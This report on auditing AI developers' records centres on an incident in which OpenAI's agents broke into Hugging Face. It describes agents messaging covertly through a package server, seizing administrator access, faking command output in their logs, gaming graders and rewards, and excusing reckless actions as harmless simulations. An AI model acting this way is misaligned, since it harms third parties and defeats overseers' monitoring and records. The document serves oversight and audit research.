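Hugging Face's list was only partly independent of the agents. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation that it rebuilt the actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, a rented environment where the agent ran programs. These logs were not simply records of activity on Hugging Face's own servers, but OpenAI did not control them, so an auditor could pick actions from them at random and look for the OpenAI transcript that accounts for each one.

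OpenAI and Hugging Face first connected their investigations by matching details. Hugging Face had detected an intruder and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, but nothing yet linked this activity to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the attack, and that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its investigation.

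Neither company could easily have linked the agents to the attack using only its own records. Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done but not who was responsible. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know that they described the attack Hugging Face had announced. A developer searching its own records may therefore need a victim's help to recognise evidence of an attack.

The records also led to different explanations of the attack. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test. METR could read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they were more interested in fooling the scorer than in finding a correct solution. METR's explanation is probably better, although it too depends on how far an agent's written reasoning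 can be trusted.

### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had evidence of the problem before July. The agents communicated through Artifactory, a service OpenAI used to supply them with software packages. In its technical report, OpenAI dated the first file that agents wrote there to 20 April and the first message to 12 May.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or monitoring detected | Response |
|---|---|---|
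| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report does not describe one |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had gained administrator access to Artifactory | OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
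| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity linked to another ExploitGym run | OpenAI stopped the tests and, a day later, found the link to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised this as a failure to notice some warnings and to act on others. The alert of 27 June is the most informative for an audit of records. Responders identified the test and the improvised message board, so the company had the relevant facts two weeks before the attack. But OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the board or understand its significance.

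An auditor who asked only for a list of runs would have missed this. The alerts and the investigators' notes on them would have been a better starting point, since they pointed to particular runs in which something unexpected had happened. OpenAI has since extended automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning to more of its training and tests. It estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, although it is easier to design a monitor for an attack that has already happened.

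### The transcripts METR received

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by searching for any agent that had used the main message board. Some of these were also in the first set.

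METR tested the new set in the right direction, from the board to the transcripts. It picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action in the transcripts that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the messages. But most transcripts were missing small pieces, so the set contained only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A sample of 100 gives only a rough figure. If METR had found the source of 92 messages, for instance, the true share could be anywhere from about 85% to 96%.

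This may be the clearest practical example of an outsider testing whether an AI developer's records are complete. The test was possible because the board was a separate record of the same activity. However, it could not reveal agents that had never used the board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through Artifactory. METR thought this estimate was plausible but did not investigate it carefully, and it found some agents exchanging files outside Artifactory.

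Agents could also have changed the records. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents gained control of the system that held it. METR saw no successful attempt to delete or edit messages and thought it unlikely that agents had altered much, but it had no transcripts from 19 July.

Some transcripts contained false entries. Agents had developed a way to run one command while appearing to run another, and METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests of the method, though it could not rule out better-hidden ones. A hash chain would not have exposed these entries, because they were already false when the system recorded them.

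In its own report, OpenAI acknowledged that agents tried to tamper with their logs, but said that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its automatic graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered outputs in the transcripts it received, unless the graders and monitors use a different record from the one METR was given. An auditor would need to ask OpenAI which record it meant.

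### What METR could not check

METR could request records from OpenAI but could not search the company's systems directly. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so METR estimated when each action took place and tested its method against exact times for 20 actions. METR also could not run the internal research model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI had blocked access to that model and said its own researchers could not use it.

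A larger restriction was the review period, which OpenAI set as 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts METR read were from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The review did not cover the messages in May, the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, or whether agents had used the board to attack anyone else. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims, so readers have only OpenAI's account of most of the events before July.

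Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR used AI agents to read them. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers could check only parts of it. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and METR did not notice for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed any lies.

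OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to its conclusions. The changes it describes are fairly specific:

- OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report had over 100, so it paraphrased some of the others.
- OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model.
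- OpenAI removed some figures about the size of the transcripts, and parts of some agents' names.

METR also changed some of the emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. It admits that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when it made judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

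METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and to have outsiders lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. An auditor could use such a list to check whether a developer's incident records include every listed case that involved that developer's models.

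### One supplier behind several incidents

One company, Irregular, built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents and also supplied other developers. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, describes a similar case at OpenAI, in which an Irregular test that should have been isolated could reach the internet. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, which OpenAI's model broke into. One of Anthropic's incidents began in almost the same way. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later said that its Irregular case was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

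Irregular said its customers' cases came from the same problem in one evaluation scenario, according to the SC Media commentary. This does not quite fit Anthropic's July account, in which each of the three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The shared fault may have been in the network setup behind the scenarios, but this is unclear from the published accounts.

A supplier that works for several developers can help an auditor find missing cases. Each developer has transcripts of its own runs, but the supplier may know every customer that used a faulty setup. The auditor could ask the supplier for every run the fault affected, then look for each one in the developers' records. If Irregular had been able to give Anthropic such a list in July, Anthropic might have found the January incident about a month earlier.

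Suppliers may not keep the records this would require. The SC Media commentary warns that logs expire, and that a supplier may change a setup without recording which jobs used the new version. It proposes that suppliers keep a dated record of every run, including the test environment version, the network access rules, the permitted targets, and the model and its safeguards. It also proposes giving customers a contractual right to ask which of their past runs used a setup that later proved faulty.

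These records would cover only the supplier's own tests. OpenAI ran ExploitGym on its own infrastructure, and the test's maintainers took no part in running it, so they had no list of runs to compare with OpenAI's. The supplier also has a reason to describe its fault as narrowly as possible, so an auditor should ask for the underlying configuration records.

### Searches of past training runs

The incidents also led both developers to look for errors in training. OpenAI used its latest research techniques to review agents' reasoning, actions and final outputs in millions of past training and evaluation runs. It found that cheating had become more common during the training runs that produced the model that drove the attack. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw that let it copy the original, and the training system rewarded it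 for the result.

OpenAI also found that agents had learned to use improvised message channels during training. In the run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed fairly steady while the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data with other agents, rose sharply, so a count of all unauthorised messages would not have shown the increase. OpenAI's published charts of unauthorised messages and of agents' attempts to probe their surroundings each cover a single training run, so outsiders cannot tell how common either behaviour was across the company's training.

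Anthropic looked for biased reasoning, in which a model recognises a rule but argues for not following it. Its automatic classifier flagged mild forms in roughly 2–4% of training episodes across five models. More worryingly, in about 0.025% of its episodes, Mythos 5 took reckless, dishonest or destructive actions and excused them on the grounds that the websites or programs were only simulated. At that rate, a reviewer would have to read about 12,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Many of these cases came from faulty tasks that the model could not complete in the intended way.

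Anthropic had not closely tracked biased reasoning before the incidents, but it could measure it afterwards by running a new test on earlier models and checkpoints it had kept from several stages of training. Saved models are therefore more useful than an old report of test results, which covers only what somebody thought to test at the time.

The records also let Anthropic reconsider its decision to release a version of Mythos 5 trained without a few tasks designed to teach the model to respect limits. Anthropic had also trained a version with those tasks, but rejected it partly because employees found the other version much more usable. After the incidents, Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint saved midway through the original run, using a larger set of such tasks. The new version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale where lower is better, compared with 4.1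 for the released model. Anthropic concluded that leaving the tasks out had been a mistake. Without the old checkpoint, it would have had to repeat the first half of the training to make the same comparison.

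## What auditors are allowed to see, and what staff can tell them

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied on records that OpenAI supplied. An auditor who receives only the records a developer selects can compare them with each other but cannot discover a run that the developer left out of all of them.

Some earlier reviews relied even more on what the developer provided. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, used non-public evidence that included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This evidence was useful for checking Anthropic's reasoning, but it could not reveal a run that the people answering had forgotten or did not want to mention.

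### The access a completeness test needs

To test for missing runs, an auditor needs at least four kinds of access:

- Read access to the systems that create the records, such as the job scheduler, storage and billing. The auditor can then run the searches and see every result, without being able to change anything.
- The right to choose samples. A developer that picks which 50 chip-hours to explain can pick 50 that it is able to explain.
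- Private interviews with staff, including the engineers who assign chips to projects.
- Permission to contact suppliers, since a cloud provider is unlikely to show a customer's usage records to a stranger.

The auditor also needs enough time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release. An auditor could hardly learn how a large company's scheduler works in that time. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, suggests that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

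*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has the most detailed plan for what auditors should see. It accompanied the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which range from limited assurance at AAL-1 to very high assurance at AAL-4. Each level includes the access auditors have at the levels below it.

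| Need | AAL-1 | AAL-2 | AAL-3 | AAL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source systems | Model access and a few internal documents | Samples of training and testing logs, and compute allocation records | Detailed logs and compute accounting | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure |
| Choice of what to examine | Not specified | Not specified | Any system, process or decision | The same, with unannounced inspections |
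| Staff interviews | Key staff | Staff in safety, security, policy and product | All relevant staff | The same, at short notice |
| Contact with suppliers | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Undisclosed training runs it could detect | None | None | Major ones, if compute accounting is adequate | Even relatively small ones |

At AAL-2, the auditor would spend months at the company and see how it allocates its compute, but still could not detect an undisclosed run. The auditor would assume that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. At the lower levels, *Frontier AI Auditing* has auditors take claims about compute largely on trust.

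An auditor at AAL-3 could conclude that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed threshold, but this depends on compute accounting, which is still mostly a plan. AAL-4 would add hardware checks that nobody can yet perform at scale. In January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and AAL-2 as achievable by the middle of the year. It said AAL-3 might be achievable in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. These last two dates look optimistic, since the paper also described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time.

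The paper very roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. A company could therefore meet both recommendations without anyone testing whether runs are missing from its records.

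The lists of typical access omit suppliers, which is a weakness. Suppliers already have invoices and delivery records, and an auditor who obtained these directly from them could find some large undeclared runs at AAL-2, without waiting for the cryptographic tools of AAL-3.

Auditors could also immediately adopt one of the safeguards against omission in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper says that if a company refuses access without an adequate reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For example, if a developer will not show the scheduler's log for a cluster of 5,000 GPUs, the auditor could count all 1.68 million of the cluster's GPU-hours in a fortnight as unexplained compute.

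### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed giving such evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, candid one-on-one conversations with staff, and protection from retaliation. They would let companies redact findings only to protect a few critical interests, such as security and intellectual property, and only within a limited time.

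Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. When Anthropic announced the partnership in September, the two companies had not yet decided what Faculty could see or how it would report. NPR pointed out that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. This seems to conflict with the letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess.

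In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that both wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. Its account relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. A contract that Reuters saw could stop an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Experts were also concerned that the two companies chose their own evaluators.

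Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

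Having employees watch the evaluators would probably hinder a search for missing runs more than the other measures Reuters reported, because an engineer is unlikely to mention an unrecorded job while a colleague is listening.

Anthropic announced firmer terms on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

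Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish on similar terms. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio started in the lowest tier, reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

METR's terms are much better than receiving a folder of selected documents, but they may not be enough for a completeness test. A risk assessment team has little reason to look at chip purchases or cloud invoices, so access equivalent to that team's might not include them. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. If the restriction on architecture covers the number of weights in a model, METR could not calculate how much compute a declared run should have needed, and would have to rely on the chip time in Anthropic's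 records.

Readers outside the company will see even less. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative. As a compromise, METR could publish unexplained compute as a percentage of capacity, which would not reveal how many chips Anthropic has.

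Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors mainly need access to people, and that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none (quoted in Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). He also worries that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. An auditor who is close to the engineers may hear about runs that are missing from the company's records, but may also be more willing to accept the engineers' explanation of why they are missing.

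### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's description of the assessors' access, which can include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers. Each assessor receives some of these, depending on its evaluation.

| Assessor | Work inside OpenAI | Relation to completeness |
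|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Includes flagged behaviours and records of interventions for selected models |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Confirming that the run is the largest would require a full list |
| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own alignment evaluations after training | Looks for missing kinds of test, which are different from missing records |
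| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training runs | Intended mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their access as "scoped" and treats the right to explain the limits of the work publicly as essential. This right helps readers judge completeness because Apollo can tell them which systems it did not search.

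Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. This criticism seems fair. Access that depends on the needs of a particular evaluation suits studying how models behave, but an auditor looking for missing runs cannot know in advance which system will contain the evidence.

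None of the embedded assessments that Anthropic and OpenAI had announced by late November had the stated purpose of checking whether compute or experiment records were complete. METR's position at Anthropic probably comes closest to allowing such a check.

### What staff may know

Staff may know about a run that is missing from every log, and one accurate account of such a run is enough to show that the records are incomplete. An engineer may remember starting a job on a machine outside the scheduler's control, or a manager may remember asking a partner company to train a model. The auditor could ask when the job ran, which machines it used and who paid for it, then look for an invoice or a file that confirms the account.

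An auditor learns much less when nobody mentions a missing run than when somebody does. Suppose a developer has 2,000 technical staff, ten of whom know about a hidden run, and the auditor interviews 60 people at random. The chance of interviewing at least one of the ten is about 26%. If each of them has a one-in-three chance of disclosing the run when asked, the chance of hearing about it is only about 10%. An auditor who initially put the chance of such a run at 10% would still put it at about 9% if nobody mentioned one in the 60 interviews.

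Choosing people by their jobs works better. Suppose four of the ten are among the 20 people who assign chips to projects, and the auditor interviews all 20. The chance that at least one of the four discloses the run is then about 80%, and if none does, the auditor's 10% estimate should fall to about 2%. These numbers are illustrative and assume that each person decides independently, but colleagues who have agreed to keep a secret are more likely to all stay silent.

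Honest staff may also not know about the run. An AI agent may have started it without anyone at the company knowing, or the people who knew may have left. An auditor should therefore be able to ask former employees what they worked on.

Staff are more likely to disclose information in private conversations. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This encouragement helps, but it is weaker than a written promise that nobody will suffer for what they say.

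### The dismissals at OpenAI

Staff must consider what might happen to them if they talk to an outsider. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. They had worked on safety, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

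The three gave their own accounts a week later in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang says she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She says she had been given access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

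*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Korbak, one of the three, believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. The three also wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership that their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking.

OpenAI rejects this explanation. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It also told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

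Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation. Balesni and Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. That has not happened so far, and METR was among the four assessors OpenAI signed in November.

The dispute could affect a search for missing runs, even though it was not about them. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an engineer at OpenAI now has to guess whether telling an evaluator about an unlisted job would count as mishandling sensitive information. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators would remove some of this uncertainty.

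Publishing what staff say may be even harder. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo's terms prevent it from publishing what it learns in discussions with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo has independent proof. This guards against rumours, but independent proof is hardest to find when a run is missing from every log.

### Whistleblower protection

Illinois's new AI law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), bars frontier developers from preventing a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers or violations, and from retaliating against one who does. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates.

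The protection is narrow and may not cover someone who knows about a missing run. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the engineer who maintains the scheduler probably does not qualify. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, and an unrecorded training run would not necessarily be either.

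A covered employee can safely report to state and federal authorities and to some people inside the company, but the law's list of recipients does not include the outside auditor that the same law requires. Other employees keep their rights under the state's general Whistleblower Act, but a cautious engineer would want legal advice before relying on those rights.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes going further at AAL-4 by paying bounties to people who disclose unaccounted compute. Bounties might persuade someone to report a hidden run even if the run broke no safety law. They would also attract false claims, so the auditor would still need to check each report against other evidence.

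### Audits that laws and the White House accord require

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring an independent audit. Other states and the federal government have taken smaller steps.

| Measure | What it does | Duty to test whether records are complete |
|---|---|---|
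| Illinois SB 315 | Requires annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | None stated |
| California SB 813 | Has a state agency convene groups to write standards for auditors | None in the Transparency Coalition's summary |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones | None in the Transparency Coalition's summary |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator | None reported |

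The Illinois audit tests whether a developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks and transparency reports. The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for this, including unredacted versions of what it published. It can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result.

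An auditor could still use the Illinois law to look for some missing runs. The law requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer manages risks from using its models internally, so an auditor has a reason to ask for a list of internal uses and test whether it is complete. The law also requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards". An auditor could argue that these include the PCAOB's rule on testing the completeness of company-produced information. That argument would cover only records that bear on the framework, so it would not justify a search for every small experiment.

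Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the two California laws as a pair, one for setting standards and the other for registering auditors. It also describes a Virginia law that directs a state commission to recommend how to license auditors. The California working groups could add a completeness test to their standards, for instance by requiring auditors to draw some samples from billing or storage systems instead of from the developer's list of runs.

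The White House accord is much less specific. Executives of six companies signed the one-page document in September, and independent evaluation is one of its four measures. Reuters reported that the document does not set out how the reviews should be conducted. A company could therefore keep its promise by commissioning tests of a finished model, without showing the evaluator any compute records.

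European rules also emphasise access to models. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers of models that could pose systemic risks should give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). An evaluator with this access can learn a lot about how a model behaves, but not whether the developer trained another one.
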